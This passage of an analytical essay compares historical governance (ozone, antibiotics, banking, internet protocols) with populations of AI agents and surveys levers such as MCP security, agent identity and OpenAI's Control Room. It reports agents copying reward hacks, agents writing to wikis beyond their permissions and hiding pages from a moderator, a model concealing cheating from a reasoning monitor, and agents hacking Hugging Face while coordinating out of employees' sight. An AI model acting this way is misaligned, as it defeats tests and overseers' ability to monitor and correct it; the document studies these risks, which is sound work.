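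Most of the efforts with no visible effect lacked such a chokepoint. Thousands of network operators decide separately whether to adopt IPv6, and millions of doctors, farmers and patients decide how to use antibiotics. Banking is an exception. Regulators have extensive powers over large banks, yet nobody has shown that the new rules made crises rarer. The cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that when people say nobody controls a system, they usually mean that nobody controls all of it, though someone may control parts.

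Private actors can also regulate themselves because they expect the government to step in otherwise, which political scientists call the *shadow of hierarchy*. In Denmark, for example, farm producers voluntarily gave up growth promoters after the first bans, and pig farmers cut their antibiotic use before officials had issued any yellow cards.

Scientists and companies have occasionally tried to restrain a risky technology themselves, and six such attempts give the idea mixed support:

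- In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard campaigned to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany, and journals eventually withheld sensitive papers. The war was the motive, and no regulator was threatening to act.
- In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They wanted partly to avoid regulation by outsiders. The US National Institutes of Health then made their recommendations a condition of funding.
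- After the anthrax attacks of 2001, biology journals tried to restrict dangerous papers, with low to moderate success. New laws had made further regulation look likely.
- Companies that make synthetic DNA agreed to screen their orders. Four firms had 80% of the market, and large pharmaceutical customers pressed them to do it. The government's later guidance was weaker than the industry's own standards.
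- Researchers in synthetic biology tried to govern their own field, without support from journals or major customers, and failed.
- A similar attempt in nanotechnology also failed. The danger there seemed less immediate.

Szilard's campaign and Asilomar were the most successful of the six, and only Asilomar took place under a clear threat of regulation. Both involved small fields in which a few respected scientists could reach most of the people whose cooperation they needed. Six examples, most of them from biology, are not enough to separate the effect of a small field from the effect of a threat of regulation.

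### Commons managed by their users

Elinor Ostrom's work is the best evidence that people can restrain themselves without a central authority. In 1990 she proposed eight principles that long-lasting systems for sharing forests, fisheries and irrigation water seemed to have in common. They include clear definitions of the resource and who may use it, rules that suit local conditions, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start low and rise with repeated offences.

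*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested these principles against 91 later studies. It scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Most of the criticism came from theoretical papers, which averaged 2.33. The review also coded 77 individual cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. For every principle, at least twice as many cases supported it as contradicted it.

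This is still a correlation, and a community that already cooperates well may find it easier to appoint monitors. Many of the case studies also didn't mention some of the principles. All three reviewers worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom was based, although they tried to limit bias by using each study's conclusions instead of their own impressions.

Some of the principles also seem to hold on a larger scale. *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems* compared the ozone layer with Indonesian forests, the Great Barrier Reef, the Rhine and Atlantic bluefin tuna, and found support for boundaries, monitoring, sanctions, rules that fit local conditions and ways to resolve conflicts. Denmark's yellow card scheme resembles Ostrom's rising penalties.

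But even Ostrom's communities needed some support from the state. One of her principles is that the government must recognize the users' right to make their own rules. Without that recognition, a fishing village cannot keep outside boats away.

### How often do such efforts succeed?

Famous cases give an inflated success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments try to redirect 100 systems and succeed with 20. Historians write about 15 of the successes and 10 of the failures. Someone who reads those histories finds 15 successes in 25 attempts and concludes that such efforts work 60% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

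The four cases partly correct for this, because each also includes less famous efforts. Together the cases produced sixteen grades: six "reversed" (two of them only probable), three "contained" and seven "not redirected". Nearly half the grades therefore record no demonstrated effect, though the count depends on how finely one divides the cases. No effort was graded "slowed", perhaps because it takes an unusually good counterfactual to show that a growing harm would otherwise have grown faster.

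Evaluations of treaties provide evidence beyond these four cases. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first quantitative synthesis of treaties' effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman told Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find the 224 evaluations. Poirier told Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*) that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

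The evaluations measured different outcomes, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Their published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed comparisons by policy area and type of enforcement, so they did not choose these after seeing the data.

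Poirier and Hoffman summarize the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such link. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to do better. Effects were larger at signing than after ratification, which suggests that the negotiations may matter more than the law they produce.

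The main difficulty with such evidence is that countries choose which treaties to join. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how badly this can mislead researchers. They took 94 statistical analyses of outcomes that have little to do with trade, such as torture and literacy, and added membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor, GATT, as a possible cause. Membership seemed to have a significant effect in about 34% of the analyses, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Membership of a treaty on trade in endangered species gave similarly high rates.

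Chaudoin and colleagues expect this bias to usually make treaties look more effective than they are, because the countries most likely to comply are also the most likely to join. That makes the poor results for environmental and human rights treaties more believable, and the good results for trade treaties less so. Two of the largest benefits in the 2022 synthesis were GATT's apparent effects on child labour and migration, which are worryingly similar to the placebo results.

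A result of "no measurable effect" can also miss real progress. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?*, better monitoring uncovers more torture, so a country's record can look worse while its behaviour improves. When nearly every country has joined a treaty, there are few non-members left for comparison. The 53 treaties in the synthesis, out of more than 250,000, are also not a random sample. The synthesis is good evidence that treaties without enforcement often disappoint, but it cannot provide a reliable success rate.

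### Why climate policy has been harder

*What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes the ozone agreements as a rare success in international environmental politics and puts climate policy at the other end of the scale. DeSombre (2000) subtitled *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular". Yet ozone depletion and climate change are both collective-action problems caused mostly by industrial gases, as Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion and the New York Times* (2019) notes, so the different outcomes must have other causes.

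Cost is one difference between the ozone and climate cases. The EPA estimated that the United States would have gained from controlling ozone-depleting chemicals even if it had acted alone. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and no large country has had as strong a reason to give them up alone. The United States never ratified the 1997 climate treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, and its withdrawal from the 2015 Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*.

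Substitutes changed the interests of the CFC makers. DuPont could expect to sell the replacements, whereas a coal company that stops selling coal usually has nothing similar to offer. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become much cheaper, which could matter more than any treaty. Some uses, such as long flights and cement, still lack a cheap substitute.

The number of sources matters too. Regulators could control most CFCs through a few producers, while carbon dioxide comes from more than a billion vehicles, as well as boilers, furnaces and power stations. Governments could instead restrict the companies that extract the fuel, which are far fewer, but those companies would lose their main business and so have a strong reason to resist.

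The Paris Agreement also has weak enforcement, because a country that misses its target faces no penalty. Each country sets its own target, and a regular "global stocktake" is meant to encourage stronger ones, so the rules can be revised much as the ozone limits could. Trade restrictions would be difficult to apply because factories use fossil energy to make almost everything, and an inspector cannot see how much went into a product. The ozone treaty's members abandoned a ban on goods made with CFCs for the same reason. The closest equivalent for climate is the European Union's carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, which is too new to judge.

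In 1990, Congress wrote the ozone treaty's requirements into the Clean Air Act with large majorities from both parties. Kalfagianni and Young report that this helped protect the requirements from later political changes. American participation in the Paris Agreement, by contrast, has depended on who was president.

Even the effect of existing climate treaties is disputed. *Environmental and economic effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol* notes that the conclusions of studies on environmental agreements range from clear benefits to empty promises.

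### Do lasting rules need a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, that international rules rarely come from foresight alone. They argue that a visible disaster weakens opposition and makes the harm of doing nothing obvious, and that rapid progress on global AI rules may have to wait for one.

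Finance fits this argument. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years after the panic of 1907, deposit insurance followed the bank closures of 1933, and the current capital standards followed the crisis of 2008. The internet's remedy for congestion also came after a breakdown. By contrast, the shortage of internet addresses has never caused a sudden failure, and IPv6, the protocol meant to fix it, has taken decades to reach about half of users. Antibiotic resistance kills more than a million people a year, but never in one event that forces governments to respond.

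Ozone fits less well because governments began to act before scientists reported the ozone hole. The United States restricted aerosols in 1978, when ozone loss was still a prediction. The environmental database SESMAD dates the UN decision to open treaty negotiations to 1981, four years before scientists reported the hole. The hole then made the problem more urgent.

The Chatham House paper cannot show how often crises lead to lasting rules, because its three detailed cases are all crises: the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic. Wilkinson and colleagues chose them because the responses differed. A proper test would also include rules that appeared without a crisis, and crises that changed nothing. The three cases suggest that the scale of a disaster is a poor guide to the response. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and led Britain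 to reorganize its cyber defences, but it produced few international rules. Covid-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, and countries still responded separately.

Wilkinson and colleagues themselves write that crises have not reliably produced good governance. Rules made in a hurry can also favour those already involved in making them. Poorer countries had little say in the new financial standards that followed the 2008 crisis, although the crisis had harmed them too.

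Their narrower claim, that a crisis leads to better rules when institutions already exist, has more support. In 2008 central banks already had the power to lend, and the Financial Stability Board grew out of an earlier forum. In the ozone case, the Vienna Convention had set the procedure for agreeing on limits before scientists announced the ozone hole.

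## How closely does a population of AI agents resemble these systems?

AI agents partly resemble all four systems. A few companies make the most capable models, much as a few firms made most CFCs. Cheating can pass from one agent to another, as resistance genes do between bacteria, and agents that run on the same model can fail together, like banks that hold the same assets. But agents can read the rules and look for ways around them. Anyone can copy some of the models, and nobody knows how many agents exist or has a single measure of the harm they do.

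### Who runs agents and how they meet

An agent combines an AI model with software that lets the model use tools, such as a web browser. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the most capable models and mostly keep them on servers they control. Other developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have released *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The operators of agents far outnumber the developers and range from large companies to individuals.

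Agents that work as a team usually share a code repository, a record of past work or a chat. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, also describe agents that call each other as tools and negotiate for their owners. Some websites, such as the social network Moltbook, exist mainly for agents. In January 2026, 4,999 posts with the same slogan appeared there within one minute (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). This was probably spam, which one person with a script could have produced, so activity on such sites is weak evidence of what agents do on their own.

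### How many agents are there?

The market research firm IDC expected 79.4 million active agents worldwide in 2026, up from 28.6 million a year earlier, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*. TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) reports 4.95 million for China. Together, these figures would give China only about 6% of the world's agents, which seems low for a country with several leading developers, so the two estimates probably count different things.

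*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware manufacturers can produce over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's best models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. This is an estimate of capacity, and there may not be enough work for that many agents.

The total also depends on what counts as one agent. Li and Bye count each continuously running session of a model, whereas *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) counts a controller and its subagents as one unit if they act as one system. A controller with 50 subagents could therefore count as 51 agents or one. Counting the entries in public registers doesn't solve the problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a register that runs on several blockchains and classed only 0.9% of its entries as genuine agents. Nearly all the rest were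 empty placeholders or mass-produced copies that their owners had hardly touched since registering them.

*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) calls most agents "virtually invisible". Without a reliable count of agents, nobody can turn the number of incidents into a rate. A thousand harmful agents would be a very different problem in a population of a million than in one of a billion.

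### Experiments on cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, to test whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

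When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record that labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

The low rate for agents working alone is slightly misleading because it depended on the instructions. When Vaid added one sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 single agents cheated without an example to copy. Seeing an accepted cheat still made a large difference to the cheating rate in all three OpenAI models below.

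| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the version or the task.

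In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even when a reviewer caught it. The reviewer, also an AI, rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated as well. Marking a cheat as rejected still made a difference, since nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it began to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, which suggests the spread depends heavily on the task.

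About 80% of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The experiments are strong evidence that cheating can spread between agents, but they don't show how often it spreads in ordinary use.

### Agents on a German wiki

In one well-documented case outside the laboratory, AI agents made about 15,000 edits to a few small German wikis in May and June 2026. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions by looking up figures on public statistics websites. According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), the agents were apparently meant to read the internet but not write to it. They found that the wikis accepted their edits, and they used the wikis to help each other. An agent that had reached the fourth question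 would post the earlier questions and its answers, so that agents still on the second could prepare.

Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, and each ran for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. When a human moderator began deleting their pages, some agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ", apparently so that the moderator would reach them last.

Four independent researchers published the records in September. They judged that OpenAI had probably deployed the agents, based on the agents' names and internet addresses. OpenAI told reporters that it couldn't respond meaningfully because it had not seen the study before publication. The researchers had no access to the agents' reasoning, so the agents' motives are unknown.

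De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used the same records to study how the agents made choices. They found that agents copied what they saw, roughly in proportion to how often it appeared. If a page made up a fifth of the latest 100 edits, agents adding to a page for the first time chose that page about a fifth of the time. Agents picked usernames in a similar way. A simple simulation in which newcomers copied pieces of recent names, and invented a piece 7% of the time, closely matched the real distribution.

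Agents that run on the same model might also choose the same names without copying anyone, but that can't fully explain the fashions, which changed within days. "Watcher" was common on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June. But the logs don't record what each agent read, so De Marzo and colleagues could test only whether the text in view predicted what agents wrote.

### Why agents on one model can fail together

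Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, argue that a population of agents running on the same model is riskier than the record of any single agent suggests. A faulty update, or a prompt that gets around the model's restrictions, can affect all of them at once.

The table shows the chance that at least a tenth of the agents fail on the same day, assuming each agent has a 1% chance of a serious error on a given day.

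| Number of agents | Each fails independently | All share the same error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same in both columns. If errors are independent, a mass failure becomes less likely as the population grows, but with a shared error every agent fails on one day in a hundred, however many agents there are.

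Real agents would fall somewhere in between, because they have different tasks and instructions. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, agents that shared a model each needed about five times the reserve against rare losses that independent agents needed. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration, so the factor of five isn't a measurement.

Failures can also spread from agent to agent. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an outbreak dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. Agents can infect each other through technical links, such as shared passwords, or by persuading each other to do something harmful, and the averages for the two routes add together. Suppose that each compromised agent compromises 0.7 others through technical links and persuades 0.8 more. Neither route could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they make 1.5. A large outbreak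 would then reach about 58% of agents, which is the solution to *S* = 1 − e^(−1.5*S*), where *S* is the share of agents reached.

Using many different models would reduce the shared errors but might not prevent agents from going wrong together. Suppose each agent does 1 unit of harm by itself, plus a fifth of the average harm the others do. The average settles at 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. If agents copy each other more in a crisis and the fraction rises to 0.6, the average doubles to 2.5, even if no two agents share a model.

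Nobody has tested whether agents copy each other more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture. They also cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), in which AI agents played a trading game that researchers had earlier run with finance professionals. The agents followed the crowd less than the professionals had. But when instructed explicitly to maximize profit, they began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable.

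### A classification of risks from interacting agents

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, cover a wider range of dangers. They distinguish sudden disasters, such as a blackout caused by an error in an AI-run power grid, from slow damage, such as growing political polarization. They then work through two invented scenarios, an electricity market and a welfare system, and identify five patterns:

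- *Herding*, in which trading agents buy or sell together and make prices swing.
- *Tacit collusion*, in which agents keep prices high without agreeing to.
- *Chaotic markets*, in which different kinds of agents react to each other unpredictably.
- *Emergent communication*, in which agents develop their own ways of exchanging information.
- *Implicit social scoring*, in which agents come to rate people although nobody designed a rating system.

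The scenarios show how such patterns could arise, but not how likely they are. Agents on the wiki coined shorthand such as "R4" for the fourth round of a task, which is some real evidence of emergent communication. Hansen and Lee's results on herding are mildly reassuring.

### Comparing agents with the four cases

AI agents resemble the ozone case mainly on the supply side. Most powerful agents depend on models from a few developers, who could change many agents at once by changing a model. But agents' activity is much harder to detect than CFC emissions, which can be measured in the air, because agents leave traces only where someone keeps records. The wiki episode became public more than two months after it ended, and only because the site's operator had kept the logs.

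Antibiotic resistance has a close parallel in the way developers train models. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who detected cheating with a monitor that read a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, the model kept cheating, but its written reasoning no longer showed that it intended to. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, including cheating that the monitor misses, just as an antibiotic favours the bacteria it cannot kill.

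The cheating in Vaid's own experiments spread without any training, more like a gene passing between bacteria on a plasmid. It also faded faster than resistance often does. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more than twice as likely as others to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. By contrast, sulfonamide resistance in London had still not fallen years after doctors almost stopped prescribing the drugs.

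Agents resemble banks in their shared exposure and their speed. The flash crash of 2010 showed that programs can disrupt a market within minutes by reacting to each other, and agents now act in many areas besides trading. But banks have capital to absorb losses such as bad loans, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent. Money can't undo some harms, such as the leak of private medical records. Agents also face attackers who look for weaknesses, and a model shared by millions of agents is an attractive target.

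Early choices among AI agents can become hard to change, as they can with internet protocols. On the wiki, newcomers copied the conventions they found, so the first agents to write on a page had a lasting influence. Each page was consistent, but conventions differed between pages, whereas the internet settled on TCP/IP. The wiki agents could work without shared conventions because they mostly needed only one page. Agents that trade or exchange data across companies need common rules, so they are more likely to settle on one dominant protocol.

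Defaults may be less reliable for AI agents than they were for the internet. Jacobson's remedy for congestion lasted partly because few people were willing to rewrite their operating systems. An agent that writes software can easily change a setting if doing so helps with its task and nothing prevents it.

### The differences that matter most

Bacteria evolve resistance to a drug without understanding it, but an agent can read a rule and reason about it, which can make it more or less likely to comply. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had instructions not to cheat, and many decided that a record of accepted cheats outweighed those instructions. But when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, a single warning from an honest teammate cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. When the record showed that it had been accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Nagaraj and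 Lee add that a system able to recognize a test may behave better during the test than afterwards. That would make its test results less trustworthy than those from a laboratory test of bacteria.

Agents also change much faster than the other systems. CFC-11 is the same molecule now as when Rowland and Molina gave their warning in 1974, so measurements taken decades apart can be compared. Developers release new models within months, and findings about one may not apply to the next. If IDC is right, the number of active agents also nearly tripled in a year. If governments waited as long as they did before the ozone treaty, they would be regulating agents that nobody used any more.

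Open-weight models further weaken the comparison with CFC producers. A factory has to keep making CFCs to keep selling them, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing. A developer that withdraws a model from its servers cannot recall the copies other people downloaded. Vaid ran two small open models on a single graphics chip, and both cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. The most capable open models need far more hardware, which limits who can run them in large numbers.

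Finally, ozone can be measured in Dobson units and bank losses in dollars, but agents might lose money, leak private data or raise prices, and these harms have no common unit. Nagaraj and Lee therefore measure each one separately. Anyone applying the four-grade scale would have to do the same, and could grade agents "contained" for fraud and "not redirected" for price-fixing in the same year.

### Can history guide decisions about agents?

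The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser urge caution about such comparisons in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They point out that people who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI draw different lessons from the wartime atomic bomb programme. Some want a huge coordinated effort, while others want tight control of information. Wartime secrecy also had unintended effects. When American physicists published fewer papers on nuclear fission, Soviet physicists took the drop as confirmation that a bomb was possible.

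Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that no historical case is a perfect match but that comparing several can reveal realistic options. Their own examples had such different outcomes that studying only one would leave someone too hopeful or too pessimistic. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, months of public hearings produced rules for recombinant DNA research, and the city later became a centre of biotechnology. American courts mostly excluded polygraph evidence, but by 1983 employers outside the federal government were using the polygraph for more than a million hiring tests a year.

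Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz base their recommendation that agents be identified and tracked on a single comparison, with ships. A ship takes months or years to build and sails under a national flag, while an agent may exist for an hour and leave no record of its owner. Tracking might still be useful for agents, but its success with ships is weak evidence that it would work.

The same objection applies to ozone, antibiotics, finance and the internet. All four resemble agents in some way, so a person who already favours a policy can usually find a case to support it. It is safer to ask why a measure worked and whether the same conditions hold for agents. For example, limits on CFCs worked partly because a few companies made most of the CFCs and nobody could copy the product for free. Both conditions hold reasonably well for models that stay on a developer's servers, but the second fails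 for any model that people can download.

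## Which of these levers could steer AI agents, and which are in use?

Most of the levers from the four cases have some counterpart for AI agents, but those in use in late 2026 affect the companies that develop models much more than the many people who run agents. Halt systems work only on a company's own computers, agent identity schemes are mostly drafts, and the latest international declaration carries no penalties.

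| Lever | Precedent | Counterpart for agents | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defaults and protocols | Congestion control in Berkeley Unix | Safe settings in the software that links agents to tools | One protocol dominates, with many protections missing |
| Identity | Authentication of bulk email | Signatures that tie an agent to a person or company | Proposals and drafts |
| Measurement | Air monitoring that exposed illegal CFC-11 | Incident reports and public tests | Some legal duties, mostly self-reported |
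| Emergency stops | Trading halts | Systems that cut off a model's output | In use inside OpenAI |
| Conditions of access | Trade restrictions in the ozone treaty | Markets and websites that turn away unsafe agents | EU rules for leading developers |
| Agreements between states | Montreal Protocol | Shared limits and alerts | Declarations and talks |
| Buffers | Bank capital | Liability and insurance | Early and patchy |

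### The Model Context Protocol

Jacobson's remedy for congestion spread because it came with software that people were installing anyway. For agents, the nearest equivalent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 as a standard way for agents to use outside tools, such as a calendar or a company database. Without a standard, developers might have to write a separate connector for every pair of agent and tool, which would mean 10,000 connectors for 20 kinds of agent and 500 tools. With MCP, each agent and each tool needs only one, for a total of 520.

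MCP becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and it spread quickly. OpenAI began supporting it in March 2025, although its competitor Anthropic had created it. MCP servers are small programs that offer tools to agents. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 possible servers by February 2026. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of computers.

Security has lagged behind. An unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark behaved normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server. A study tested servers that restrict who can use them and found that 96.6% had a flaw in how they registered new users' software. Some of these flaws let attackers intercept login codes. MCP's designers introduced a better registration method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so existing software would still work.

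In April 2026 OX Security reported a problem that is harder to fix. When an agent's software starts an MCP server on the user's computer, it passes a command from a settings file to the operating system without checking the command. An attacker who can change the file can therefore run any program. The official toolkits for building MCP servers contain this behaviour, so every server built with them inherits it. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start, but every existing server of this type would have stopped working until its author published the necessary details. Anthropic replied that MCP relies on the settings file being trustworthy, and that developers of applications that use MCP are responsible for safeguards.

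Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP's designers should improve security now, because each new server makes a later change harder. They draw on the history of internet upgrades and suggest measures like those that spread web encryption. Someone could offer free, automatic security checks for servers, the official toolkits could warn users before an agent connects to an unverified server, and governments could require verification for the servers they rely on.

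Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that these measures can spread only protections that already exist. If a tool's description contains a hidden malicious instruction, an agent may obey it, and no protocol can fully prevent that. Developers also update their models every few months, so these weaknesses can appear or disappear much faster than people's susceptibility to scams changes. Bucknall and colleagues claim that the conditions for a lasting security problem in MCP are present, but they do not claim to have shown that MCP already has one.

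### Who controls MCP?

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's charter allows at most eight top-tier members, currently Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Second-tier members share one board seat, and lower tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter.

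Two lead maintainers hold final authority over MCP for life. Only they can propose changes to its governance, and contributors cannot remove them. Other Linux Foundation projects are more open. Contributors to Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, elect its steering committee for two-year terms.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could use this power to favour their employers' products or refuse a security measure their employers dislike, though they do not accuse anyone of abusing it. Unhappy developers could copy the public code and start a rival, but most companies that might support one already back MCP.

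Concentrating control of a project in a few people helps security only if those people want the change. The usual defence of concentration is that a fast-growing project needs a small group in charge. Bucknall and colleagues accept that it might even be necessary for security, because a few leaders can impose a change from the top. Web encryption supports this view, since a handful of browser makers did much to spread it. But MCP's leadership was already concentrated when OX Security reported its findings, and MCP's security policy still left the problem to application developers.

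### Identity and attribution

Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to authenticate their email, but no comparable rule covers AI agents in general. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes *identity binding*, which links an agent's actions to a person or company. Someone first has to verify the identity of that person or company and then attach it to the agent. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action, much as a vehicle registry connects a number plate to a driver.

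Identity binding would make it harder for one person to pose as thousands of independent agents, and people harmed by an agent would know whom to sue. Chan and colleagues also propose certificates that confirm facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use. An *agent ID* would hold these certificates for one running copy of an agent. Each copy needs its own ID because two copies of the same model can have different owners and behave differently.

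Parts of this already exist. Banks check their customers' identities, and many websites require a login, so an agent that uses its owner's account there can be traced. Agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable system.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Bucknall and colleagues, its work so far includes a concept paper on agent identity and authorization and a request for comments on agent security. In 2025, the Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) began drafting a method for automated visitors to sign their requests, so that a website can check whose software is visiting. Another draft from that year would extend OAuth, a widely used system for granting access to accounts, so that it records both the user and the agent acting for them.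 Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft has no official standing until the IETF approves it.

People who run harmful agents have little reason to give them IDs. Chan and colleagues note that IDs also need widespread adoption, because they are useless if nobody recognizes them. Websites could turn away agents without IDs, but the first to do so would lose legitimate business. An ID shows who is responsible for an agent, not whether the agent is safe, and a fraudster could register under a front company.

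Some of the other tools that Chan and colleagues describe help even the first person to adopt them. Oversight software lets a user step in before an agent acts, and *rollbacks* undo an action afterwards, such as a mistaken change to a company's records. An organization with little money might therefore start with these.

### Incident reports and public tests

Scientists exposed illegal CFC-11 production by measuring the air, but most evidence of what agents do is in the private logs of the companies that run them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had been working together for months, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", and it has since expanded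 its monitoring.

Some reporting is compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Chan and colleagues propose a system in which anyone who deals with an agent, not just its developer, could report an incident, as could other agents.

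Reports from outsiders matter because companies may not notice their own incidents or may prefer not to disclose them. The unexplained HFC-23 emissions show how inaccurate self-reported figures can be. Websites and tool servers could monitor agents independently, as the German wikis did, because agents have to connect to them to do much of their work. But a rise in reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that agents were doing more harm, that there were more agents, or that people had become better at noticing problems.

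Public tests depend less on what companies choose to disclose. Governments and companies that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in November 2026 agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of them. A shared format would make models easier to compare, but each new version would need fresh tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

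### Emergency stops

A five-second trading pause helped end the flash crash of 2010. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that can halt its models in a similar way. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks every company research job that uses a model, including training, testing and data processing, and can stop any of them.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Control Room works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When they detect a serious problem, they send the training job's number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers store permissions temporarily instead of checking them afresh for each request. If Control Room breaks down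 or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse the requests it controls until it is working again.

The 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. Detecting a problem can take much longer. Messages between OpenAI's agents, for example, went unnoticed for months. Even in 35 seconds, a thousand agents each taking one action per second would take 35,000 actions.

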